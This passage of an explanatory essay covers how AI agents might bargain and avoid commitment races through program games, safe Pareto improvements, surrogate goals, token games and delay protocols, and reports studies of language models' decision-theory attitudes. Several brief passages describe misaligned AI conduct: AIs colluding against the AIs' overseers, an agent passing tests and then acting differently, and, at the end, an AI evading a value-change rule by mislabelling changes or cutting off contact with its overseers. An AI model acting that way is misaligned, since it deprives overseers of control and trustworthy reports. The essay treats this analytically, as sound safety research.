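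Duclaux and colleagues then worked out the outcome for every pair in a set of eight programs and found 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points of the full set of equilibria. These fall into three groups. In one, both players always cooperate and get 2, and in another, both always defect and get 0. The third contains a single equilibrium in which both cooperate 11 times in 18 and each gets 1.5 on average. Letting programs read each other therefore added good equilibria without removing mutual defection.

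They also simulated populations in which successful programs became more common. Every simulated population ended up fully cooperating with these eight programs, and 97.5 per cent did with a set of ten. A few outcomes are uncertain because they depend on whether one program can prove, within its length limit, that another program's search has failed, and nobody knows how long such a proof has to be. If the proofs fit within the limit, the figure for the eight programs falls from 100 to 95.9 per cent.

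These results are encouraging, but they are all about the Prisoner's Dilemma. They don't show how a population would settle a game like Chicken, in which each player wants a different equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues also see cooperation between programs as a possible danger. If people use AIs to check other AIs' work, AIs that cooperate may be colluding against their overseers. Transparency that helps AIs avoid fighting could also help them collude.

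### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which can make disagreement less harmful without settling who should get what. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. An SPI is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. Formally, let **p** be the list of programs the agents would have used, and let *f* be a rule for changing those programs. The rule is an SPI if, for every **p** in some set, each agent does at least as well under *f*(**p**) as under **p**. The agents don't need to know which **p** they would have used.

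For example, two parties on the verge of war over a territory could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Both would keep their odds and avoid the destruction. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans for 2026, mentions single combat as a possible historical precedent.

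SPIs grew out of an older idea called surrogate goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. An agent adopts an extra goal so that others will threaten that goal instead of the things it originally cared about. For example, a man might make himself dread being shot with a water pistol slightly more than being shot with a real gun. A robber who knows this can threaten him with a water pistol, and if the robber shoots, the man gets wet instead of wounded.

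Others will accept this only if the agent gives in to the new kind of threat as readily as to the old one. In the illustration below, Bob threatens Alice to get something worth 20 to each of them. She gives in 70 per cent of the time, whichever threat he makes. Her losses are measured by her original goals.

| | Ordinary threat | Threat to the surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to Bob of carrying out the threat | 10 | 9 |
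| Loss to Alice if he carries it out | 100 | 0 |
| Bob expects | 11 | 11.3 |
| Alice expects | −44 | −14 |

Bob slightly prefers to threaten the surrogate goal, and Alice is much better off if he does. Because she is as likely to give in as before, he has almost no reason to change his demand. If he doubts that she would take the new threat seriously, she can compensate him by giving in just as often to surrogate threats that are even easier for him to carry out. DiGiovanni points out that an agent can get the same result without changing what it values, as long as its policy is to respond to threats in this way.

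### Demands of 50 and 80 per cent

Agents can also agree in advance on what happens if bargaining fails. In DiGiovanni's example, agents A and B are negotiating over which values to give a successor AI, and each submits a program to a central server. A's program demands 50 per cent of the influence over those values whatever happens. B's program demands 80 per cent and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 per cent, so the device goes off.

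Suppose each agent instead puts its original program inside a renegotiation program. The new program checks whether the other side is also using a renegotiation program. If not, it does what the original program would have done. If so, it makes the same demand as before, but if the demands clash, it proposes that both sides try to take over without using doomsday devices. If both programs make this proposal, they carry it out.

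| A's program | B's program | Demands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 50% and 80% | Doomsday device |
| Renegotiation | Original | 50% and 80% | Doomsday device |
| Original | Renegotiation | 50% and 80% | Doomsday device |
| Renegotiation | Renegotiation | 50% and 80% | Contest without the device |

A does not have to accept that B deserves 80 per cent, and B does not have to lower its demand. The contest may still be violent, but it is better for both than the device. If only one side renegotiates, that side does no worse than it would with its original program, provided the other side's program stays the same.

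### A minimum payoff when bargaining fails

In a result first circulated in 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues asked when agents would choose to renegotiate. They considered players who know each other's payoffs and submit programs at the same time. Each player maximizes expected utility given its own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about the other's program. The players are willing to renegotiate if they are certain that nobody will punish them for it. Not punishing them means that, when renegotiation fails, the other program responds to a renegotiation program just as it would have responded to the original program inside it.

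Besides being willing, both sides have to propose the same alternative. If A proposes a contest without the device and B proposes a lottery that favors B, the device still goes off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. It could put the agents back in the kind of dispute they were trying to escape.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution in which each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept. If the two sets overlap, a rule picks an outcome from the overlap that they cannot both improve on. A program can also make its set depend on the other program's, so it can accept a modest outcome from a stubborn opponent without giving up a better outcome with a generous one.

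In Chicken, a driver who concedes fully gets −1. Suppose both drivers have committed to daring. Row can offer to accept any outcome that gives Column exactly −1 and Row at least −1, and Column can make the corresponding offer. Both offers allow an outcome where each driver gets −1 instead of −10. The drivers could reach it with, for example, a lottery in which they crash one time in 19 and otherwise both swerve. In the scheduling example, the two stubborn assistants would meet in slot 3, which is worth 1 to each employer.

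In general, each player is guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, so no player does worse than by conceding fully. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without hurting the other. Offering more could hurt Row, because if Row were also willing to accept outcomes that gave Column more than −1, Column would have a reason to leave Row's favorite outcomes out of its own set. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players may do no better than this guaranteed minimum, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

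The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Each program must be able to read the other's code exactly and recognize a renegotiation program. Each player must be certain that accepting more outcomes won't lead the other to withdraw outcomes that player likes. When two programs give a player the same expected utility, the player must prefer the one with more chances to agree. Players also need a common rule for choosing among the outcomes both accept, but this should not start another dispute, because each player can adjust its set to get the same result under a different rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare settling on a rule to agreeing on a programming language.

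### When cheaper conflict encourages higher demands

An agent that expects failed bargaining to be less costly may demand more, as in the earlier example of Clippy and Friendly. In the commitment race, these higher demands could cancel out the benefit of making conflict less costly. Suppose two drivers who both commit to daring now get a minimum of −1 each instead of −10. As noted earlier, even drivers with accurate beliefs then have no reason to hold back. The table gives each driver's expected payoff under the original rules, with the minimum but no change in behavior, and with the minimum when both drivers respond by always committing.

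| Drivers' beliefs | No minimum | Minimum, same behavior | Minimum, both always commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | −0.53 | −0.50 | −1 |
| Each thinks the other has a 2% chance of committing | −10 | −1 | −1 |

Drivers who badly misjudge each other are much better off with the minimum, whether they behave as before or become more aggressive. Drivers with accurate beliefs rarely crash anyway, so they gain almost nothing if they behave as before and lose if they become more aggressive.

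Agents could refuse to take part in an SPI unless the other side makes the same demands it otherwise would have. DiGiovanni defines this condition in two ways. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demand it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not take part.

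Suppose an AI demands 60 per cent from everyone because it expects most others to use SPIs. It satisfies participation independence, because it treats everyone alike. But it violates foreknowledge independence if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known that a particular counterpart would not take part. The extra ten percentage points could then cause a real war with that counterpart. DiGiovanni finds the exact argument for requiring foreknowledge independence less clear, although the requirement would prevent an SPI from making conflict more likely with agents that don't use one.

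The guarantee of a minimum payoff relies on players not expecting the other side to demand more. If A offers to renegotiate only with a B that hasn't become more aggressive, B would lose the offer by becoming more aggressive, so A shouldn't expect B to do so. DiGiovanni now sees two weaknesses in this argument. First, an agent might base its demand on something crude, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all, because it fears that others could exploit its use of more detailed information. Second, the published algorithm offers the minimum to any program that renegotiates in the right form, however aggressive it is. Making the offer conditional appears to fix the second weakness, but he hasn't yet confirmed this formally.

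### Better than the default, but not necessarily best

Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in the original argument for SPIs. Suppose Alice would normally tell her AI representative to pursue her own goals. Giving it a surrogate goal may be better for both her and Bob than this default. But she could also tell it never to give in to threats, and a surrogate goal that is better than her default may not be better than this option. If she thinks Bob will back down, she may prefer to resist.

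Renegotiation programs can help close the gap because they can contain any program, including one that never gives in. Alice can resist Bob's threats and still agree to a less destructive outcome if he carries them out. This again depends on the assumptions about how she expects Bob to respond.

Oesterheld also suggests adopting surrogate goals before deciding on any other commitments. Suppose Alice orders her AI to resist 90 per cent of threats, knowing that she will later give it a surrogate goal. She can be this tough because the threats Bob carries out will no longer hurt anything she cares about. Bob can foresee this and may refuse to threaten the surrogate goal. If the AI adopts the surrogate goal first and then decides how often to resist, it makes that decision knowing that carried-out threats would harm something it cares about.

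DiGiovanni considers it arguable, but not established, that surrogate goals work only in this order. If they do, an AI that rushes to commit to a demand could lose the chance to use them.

### Settling a dispute with tokens

Surrogate goals are hard to use if other agents cannot tell what an AI's goals are. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for commitments that others can check afterwards from the agents' actions. Courts could enforce such commitments, or agents could keep them to protect their reputations. In a token game, the players first agree on a real outcome for each combination of labels. They then choose their labels in secret, reveal them at the same time and carry out the outcome they agreed on for that combination.

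In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld apply this to a version of Chicken in which Column can also concede, which gives Row 8 and Column 0. Column would never concede on its own, because swerving always gives it a better payoff. But conceding produces the highest total payoff, which the players can share if they can pay each other.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
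| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Row dares, Column swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Row swerves, Column dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the tokens show that Row dares and Column swerves, Column actually concedes and Row pays 3 to Column. If both tokens are "dare", the players hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

Each payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so nobody does worse, whatever labels the players choose. The token game also gives players no new reason to be aggressive, because in both games daring is the better choice if the chance that the other player will dare is below one in six. This is an advantage over a fixed minimum payoff. Conflicting demands can still end in a real crash, however. The argument assumes that players ignore any option that is always worse than another option, and that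 they play two games with the same structure in the same way.

Token games don't help in every dispute. In the earlier Chicken table, the payoffs add up to −1 in every outcome except a crash, so conceding creates nothing extra to share, and no token game with payments is an SPI. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider. The drivers promise that if both choose the "dare" token, both will actually swerve and each will pay the outsider 9.5. This avoids the crash but still leaves each driver with −10, so the incentives are unchanged.

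The outsider pays the drivers in advance for the chance of receiving this money. If each driver chooses "dare" one time in 19, the chance is worth 19/361, or about 0.053. The drivers share this sum, which raises each one's expected payoff from −0.53 to −0.50. But they must be able to pay as much as they would have lost in a crash, which may be impossible if the dispute is over survival. They must also avoid making other commitments before the sale, since they could raise the price by committing to behave more dangerously.

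Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several designs on 50,000 randomly generated two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. Token games with payments made SPIs available much more often than earlier methods. However, payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which SPI to use, because they could transfer the gains between them. Since the payoffs were random, the results provide little evidence of how often real disputes between AIs would have a suitable structure.

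### A delay before commitments bind

Another design, the boomerang protocol, lets agents revoke a commitment during a fixed delay before it becomes binding. The name comes from the image of a driver who throws out a steering wheel that flies back, and who can then choose whether to catch it. Agents publish their commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records the order of publication.

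Before the delay ends, each agent submits a sealed final decision that others can't read and that it can't change. It reveals the decision afterwards. An agent that committed later may make its decision depend on the earlier agent's, but the earlier agent may make its decision depend on the later one's only if the later agent allows it.

Suppose each driver gets −100 in a crash, 10 for daring while the other swerves, and −20 for swerving while the other dares. Alice commits to daring, and one second later Bob does the same without having seen her commitment. During the delay he learns that she committed first, so he submits a sealed decision to revoke his commitment if she keeps hers. Alice keeps hers, and Bob swerves. Whatever Alice does, Bob's conditional decision serves him at least as well as insisting on daring. If she revokes her commitment, he gets 10 either way, and if she keeps it,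 he gets −20 instead of −100.

The delay also gives agents time to notice conflicts they had not foreseen, to think again if they committed before considering an important possibility, and to find better deals. For example, Bob might offer to stop his car, admit publicly that Alice is the tougher driver and pay her 1 if she stops too. He would get −1 instead of −20, and she would get 11 instead of 10.

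Agents still race to publish first under the protocol, because whoever does so usually gets to dare. Other races can start during the delay. If agents could end the delay early, each would hurry to do so. Even with a fixed delay, an agent might seal its final decision immediately after publishing its commitment. This would make it look committed, because an agent that leaves itself no time to reconsider has probably not decided to back down. If other agents responded to this signal, every agent would have a reason to seal quickly. One remedy is to forbid sealing until part of the delay has passed.

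Agents might also get around the rules. An agent could announce its decision publicly and pay a trusted third party to seal it, or it could bind itself outside the system. It might also dare even when it was second, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. The protocol therefore works only if participants find its commitments easier to make or more credible than the alternatives. Its designer considers this the hardest part of the proposal.

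Sealing a decision also does not hide it from an agent that can predict it. If Alice can predict that Bob will dare unconditionally, she has a reason to revoke her commitment, so Bob has a reason to make that decision. The protocol works best when agents cannot predict each other well, unlike program games, which require agents to read each other's code.

### What agents must be able to verify

Whether most of these designs work depends on how much agents can learn about each other. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, and players don't randomize over programs, then conditional programs lead to the same equilibrium outcomes as the original game without randomization. An agent that others can observe only in a fixed set of tests could be in this position, because it could pass every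 test and still act differently in a real negotiation. In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency generally increased cooperation, with exceptions in narrow ranges at low transparency.

Before renegotiating, an agent must verify what the other side would have demanded otherwise, as Clippy would have had to do. DiGiovanni hopes surrogate goals could make this unnecessary. If an AI adopted a surrogate goal and then took over all of the bargaining, others might only need to verify that its goals had changed. Token games require less insight into how an agent thinks, but someone still has to enforce the agreed outcomes, and there may be no court that can hold a powerful AI to its promise.

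The guarantee of a minimum payoff also assumes that agents choose their programs independently, while an agent in a commitment race tries to influence the others by committing first. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument does not need this assumption, but he thinks this needs a more careful check. Until that is done, the guarantee is least certain in commitment races, where agents would need it most. Early AIs might also learn to bind themselves before they can show each other how they would have bargained. They could then race to commit but could not use renegotiation to limit the damage.

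## Whether early AI systems should put off commitments

An early AI system might avoid many of these mistakes by not binding itself until it understands bargaining better. The benefit of waiting depends partly on how well the system can already reason about commitments. Researchers have begun to test this ability, though not yet in anything like a commitment race.

### Programs written by language models

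In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could play program games. They first checked whether the models could understand strategies written as code. They collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked each model to predict, from the code alone, whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

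The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84 per cent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognizing well-known strategies by their names. Some models did well only when they reasoned step by step. Mistral Small was right 40 per cent of the time when it answered immediately, worse than a coin toss, and 80 per cent of the time when it reasoned first. Programs that act partly at random were harder to predict.

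Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of a match's ten stages, each agent described a strategy in words and turned it into code, and the two programs played ten rounds. Before writing its next program, an agent could read its opponent's last one. The researchers told some agents to maximize their own score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped.

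These instructions affected the programs. Only the deceptive agents wrote feints. The cooperative agents relied heavily on countermeasures and did most of the imitating of opponents. But the deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents in either the Prisoner's Dilemma or a less familiar game in which players collect coins on a grid.

This is mildly encouraging for conditional commitments, which work only if agents can understand what others have committed to. The models date from 2025, and newer ones probably read code more accurately. However, a short program is much easier to read than the neural network that wrote it. The agents could also rewrite their programs after every stage, so a bad choice bound them for only ten rounds.

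### Commitments that need everyone's consent

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn by trial and error and can choose whether to bind themselves. Each turn, every agent first proposes what it will do. The agents then see all the proposals, and each decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If they all commit, they have to carry it out; otherwise, they all choose freely.

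Zhu and colleagues prove that this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. Once both have proposed to cooperate, a player who commits gets 3, while a player who declines can expect both to defect and gets 1. They also trained agents to consider how their proposals would affect the others' willingness to commit. They report that these agents earned more than those trained by several other methods, including one that let agents sign contracts to pay each other.

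The need for unanimous consent also prevents incompatible commitments. If two drivers in Chicken both proposed to dare, either could decline, and they would then play the ordinary game. They would still have to work out who should swerve, but neither would be committed to daring. A driver also couldn't gain by committing first, because no proposal binds anyone until the other driver has seen it and agreed. An AI that could bind itself without anyone's consent would not have this protection.

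### What models say about decision theory

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and others published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is evidence of what similar agents will do. According to the research organization Epoch AI, the set is now called DTBench and contains 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have correct answers, and guessing would get 40 per cent of them right. The other 130 are about a model's attitudes, such as whether it would recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

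Models can now answer most of the factual questions, but their attitudes are harder to interpret. Emery Cooper examined the attitude questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. She set aside 16 that also measured something else. One of these asks whether an AI assistant must warn its user that a program will learn to behave as CDT recommends. The model said no all four times, which counts as a CDT answer, but it may have thought that assistants have no such duty. Cooper thought EDT and FDT agree on 13 of the remaining 17 questions, so on those the model was departing from both theories. Only two of the 17 depended on whether an agent is updateless.

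Training can also change these attitudes unintentionally. The research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an experiment with reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scores well. The model, Kimi K2.6, played a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself in 32 scenarios, such as one where two market stalls had to set their prices. In the basic version, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1.

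The model answered each scenario 16 times, and each answer's score was its average result against the other 15. If nine answers in ten cooperate, a cooperating answer scores about 0.8 and a defecting one about 1.8. Training therefore favors defection, even though the average score falls as more answers defect.

None of the scenarios mentioned decision theory, but after training Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two the other way. According to the note, however, the experiment made the effect as easy as possible to observe. AI companies are unlikely to train models on games this close to the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, and they might be able to reverse the effect with further training.

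A shift from EDT to CDT has little bearing on commitment races, since both theories are updateful and under either one Alice should swerve once she sees the other driver dare. One of DTBench's developers has said the team would like to cover updatelessness but does not consider it a priority. The models' stated preferences may be more relevant. When asked for the correct decision theory, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT, which is updateless, in all 100 answers. But a commenter on the note suspected that models say what they think the user wants to hear, and a model that praises FDT in conversation might not follow it in a negotiation.

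The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda says that, "anecdotally", current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), even when given a lot of context, although they can help with some conceptual tasks. The agenda proposes testing whether models overlook relevant SPIs or endorse commitments that would rule them out, but it reports no results. The Center expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining problems, and it is unsure how much we can learn about later models from current ones.

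None of this evidence shows whether AI systems would race to commit. No agent in these experiments had to choose between binding itself permanently and thinking longer, and none could gain by committing first. To test for a race, researchers would have to let agents decide when to lock in a demand, penalize incompatible demands, and vary how much each agent could learn about the other beforehand.

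### The case for waiting

An agent that waits can correct its estimates of other agents and may think of possibilities it had missed. The game of Chicken can roughly illustrate the value of waiting. Suppose Alice thinks the share of crazy drivers is equally likely to be 2 or 14 per cent. Her average estimate is 8 per cent, so if she has to choose a policy now, she should always dare, which has an expected utility of −0.8.

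Suppose she could find out the true share by studying the road for a year. If it was 2 per cent, she would always dare and expect −0.2. If it was 14 per cent, she would plan to swerve when the other driver dares, and get −1. Her average would be −0.6, so the study is worth 0.2. But her opponent may commit to daring before she finishes, in which case she swerves and gets −1. In this example, she should wait if the chance of that is below one half.

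An agent has more reason to put off a commitment that will govern many encounters, because the agent would repeat any mistake in each of them. This matters for AI systems that can bind their successors. Developers could also make such mistakes before any AI can bargain at high stakes. For example, they might train a model to punish anyone who asks for more than an equal split, and its successors could inherit this policy.

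### Do attitudes to decision theory correct themselves?

The Center doubts that a capable AI would notice and fix such mistakes in decision theory. Its agenda states, citing work by Cooper and others, that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting. The Center therefore asks whether future AIs' willingness to use SPIs could depend on the attitudes of earlier AIs or people, even if nobody had locked those attitudes in.

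Soares and Fallenstein made a related argument in 2015, in response to the objection that programmers need not get decision theory right because an AI could improve its own. A CDT agent that faces copies of itself may see no reason to change its decision theory. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma described above, each copy treats the other's decision as causally independent of its own, so it expects to lose one point by rewriting itself to cooperate, whatever the other does. Neither copy rewrites itself and both get 0, although both would have got 1 if they had. More thought along the same lines would lead the agent to the same answer.

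The argument does not apply to every flaw. As explained earlier, a CDT agent has good reason to change how it will respond to predictors that haven't examined it yet. Developers can also change an AI's attitudes from outside, as the Kimi experiment shows. According to the research note, stronger models have so far been less sympathetic to CDT. But developers trained these models separately, so the trend doesn't show that any one of them would correct itself.

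If the claim is right, an early mistake would be more serious because nobody could rely on the AI to undo it later, which is a reason to wait. But an AI that began with a poor theory would not necessarily reach a better one by delaying its commitments and reflecting. Delay would then be useful mainly because it gave people time to find the mistake and retrain the AI.

### Deals that depend on not knowing who will win

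Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) that waiting can rule out deals that would benefit everyone. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning, but only if they agree to it before they know whether lightning will strike the house. Forethought thinks some agreements about the future likewise have to be made while the outcome is still unknown.

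Its main example is a deal between the United States and China. Suppose that without a deal, one will gain a decisive advantage through AI and end up with 10,000 units of resources, and the other will end up with 1. Both are risk-averse, and each values every tenfold increase in resources equally. Forethought therefore sets utility equal to the base-10 logarithm of resources, so 10,000 units have a utility of 4 and 1 unit has a utility of 0.

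If the odds are even, each side has an expected utility of 2 without a deal. A guaranteed 100 units also has a utility of 2, so each side would accept any guaranteed amount above 100. An even split would give each side 5,000. Together they need only 200 units to do as well as they would without a deal, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to share. The table shows how this surplus shrinks as the United States becomes more likely to win.

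| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Suppose that the odds are even today but that in a year one side or the other will have a 90 per cent chance of winning. The surplus will then have fallen to 6,016, whichever side is ahead. Once the winner is known, it has no selfish reason to share anything. Forethought shows that as long as both sides hold the same rational estimate of the odds, the expected surplus never grows with time. The stronger side may still be tempted to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share to settle early.

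The result depends on how much each side dislikes risk. If both valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units on average, and neither would prefer a guaranteed 5,000. The sides must also agree on the odds. If each were confident of winning, there might be no split both would accept.

Forethought also considers smaller deals. In one, Annie and Bob will either both receive 100 units or both receive 10, with equal probability. Annie cares only about her average payoff, while Bob is risk-averse. He promises her 30 units if they receive 100, and she promises him 8 if they receive 10. The deal raises her average from 55 to 66. For Bob, it is as good as an increase in guaranteed income from 31.6 units to 35.5. They could not make this deal after learning how much they would receive.

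### Early deals and early demands

Forethought's argument is about agreements that both sides accept, whereas agents in a commitment race bind themselves to demands unilaterally. An AI could follow both pieces of advice by putting off unilateral commitments while remaining willing to sign joint agreements.

In practice, the two are hard to separate. At even odds, both sides would accept any split that gives each more than 1 per cent. A deal is worth most at this point, but each side also has the most to gain by committing first. If the United States could bind itself to taking 9,000 units, China would do better to accept the remaining 1,000 than to gamble. If both bound themselves to demanding 6,000, the deal would fail and each would be left with a gamble worth 100 units. Negotiating early could therefore start the kind of race that delay was supposed to prevent.

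Enforcement raises a similar problem. Whichever side later pulled ahead would gain by breaking the deal, and no higher authority could stop it. Forethought suggests that each side could hand decisions about retaliation to AI systems that would punish violations even when this no longer served their side's interests. Alternatively, the two powers could build a joint enforcement force run by AI. Both options require credible commitments from early AI systems that nobody has tested much. Forethought expects these systems to answer small violations with small responses, which would make them less crude than a doomsday device, but a mistaken response could still be hard to stop.

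Forethought mainly worries that people may make early deals before they are wise enough. Its example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people knew little about shares and were struggling with hyperinflation, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich.

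It suggests several safeguards. Society could cap what people can stake at, say, 10 per cent of their claim on future resources. The parties could also agree to cancel a deal if a later AI model judged it unwise given what they could have known at the time. This would preserve some of the benefits of waiting, but the losing side would always have a reason to argue that the deal had been unwise, and the later model would have to tell poor judgment from bad luck. The parties could also limit how long a deal lasts. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, allowed for a review after 30 years. But if both parties knew a deal was about to expire, they might race to be in the strongest position when it did.

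An AI that waits may also lose out to one that doesn't, since the other side has a reason to commit first if it knows the AI will wait. A developer that required its own AI to wait could make matters worse unless other developers did the same. The developer could train the AI to resist demands made in the meantime, but this would itself be an early commitment, and the AI would need some standard for deciding which demands to resist.

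Commitments to SPIs could also come too late. The Center notes that conflict might break out before AIs make them. It also considers that SPIs might be harder to arrange once one side has moved, in which case an AI that moves second could lose the opportunity. The Center wants AIs to avoid premature demands, but it worries that measures to prevent such demands might also delay useful commitments.

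### What developers could do

Developers could try to teach AI systems about bargaining without exposing them to information that others could exploit. An AI that learns what a particular rival has committed to may come under pressure to give way. Learning that SPIs exist, or that reasonable agents have different standards of fairness, seems safer because it reveals nothing about any particular rival. The Center mentions including high-quality material about SPIs in training data as one simple measure. It also hopes to produce a short checklist, for AIs and the people working with them, of decisions that could rule SPIs out.

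It is hard to be sure which lessons are safe to teach AI systems. An AI that expected SPIs to make conflict less damaging might raise its demands, and one that learned about commitment races might make a commitment immediately to try to win one. Training can also have effects far beyond its subject. For example, Kimi became more favorable to CDT after training on games about market stalls. The Center plans to focus on clear, narrow failures of reasoning, partly because broader attempts to change how AIs bargain could have large side effects.

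It is also unclear which attitudes developers should aim for. According to the research note on Kimi, AIs that follow CDT may be more likely to fight each other over territory inside a company's systems, and may miss ways of avoiding the worst outcomes. But CDT might make it harder for AIs with dangerous goals to carry out some takeover plans, for example because they would be less willing to cooperate with copies of themselves.

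A second measure is to require AI systems to consult human overseers before making any commitment they cannot undo. This would give people a chance to catch mistakes, and an AI that was unsure about decision theory would not have to rely on its own judgment. It would help only if the overseers understood the problem. They might approve a demand that looked fair without considering what would happen if the other side had made a demand too. Consultation also takes time, and in a crisis there might be nobody to consult. A rival that knew about the requirement could commit while the AI waited for an answer.

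Developers should also check that rules they adopt for other reasons do not accidentally block SPIs. The Center gives the example of a developer that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval, to prevent it from acquiring bad goals. Adopting a surrogate goal counts as a change of values. If a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt one, even if this would prevent further destruction. The Center suggests an exception that would let the AI adopt a surrogate goal when it cannot check with humans.

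The Center thinks the exception would add very little risk of misalignment. But an AI that wanted to escape the rule could describe some other change as a surrogate goal, or cut off contact with its overseers so that the exception applied. Developers could instead keep the ban and allow the AI to respond to threats as if it had a surrogate goal, which requires no change in its values. Other AIs might find such a policy harder to verify than a change of goals, however.
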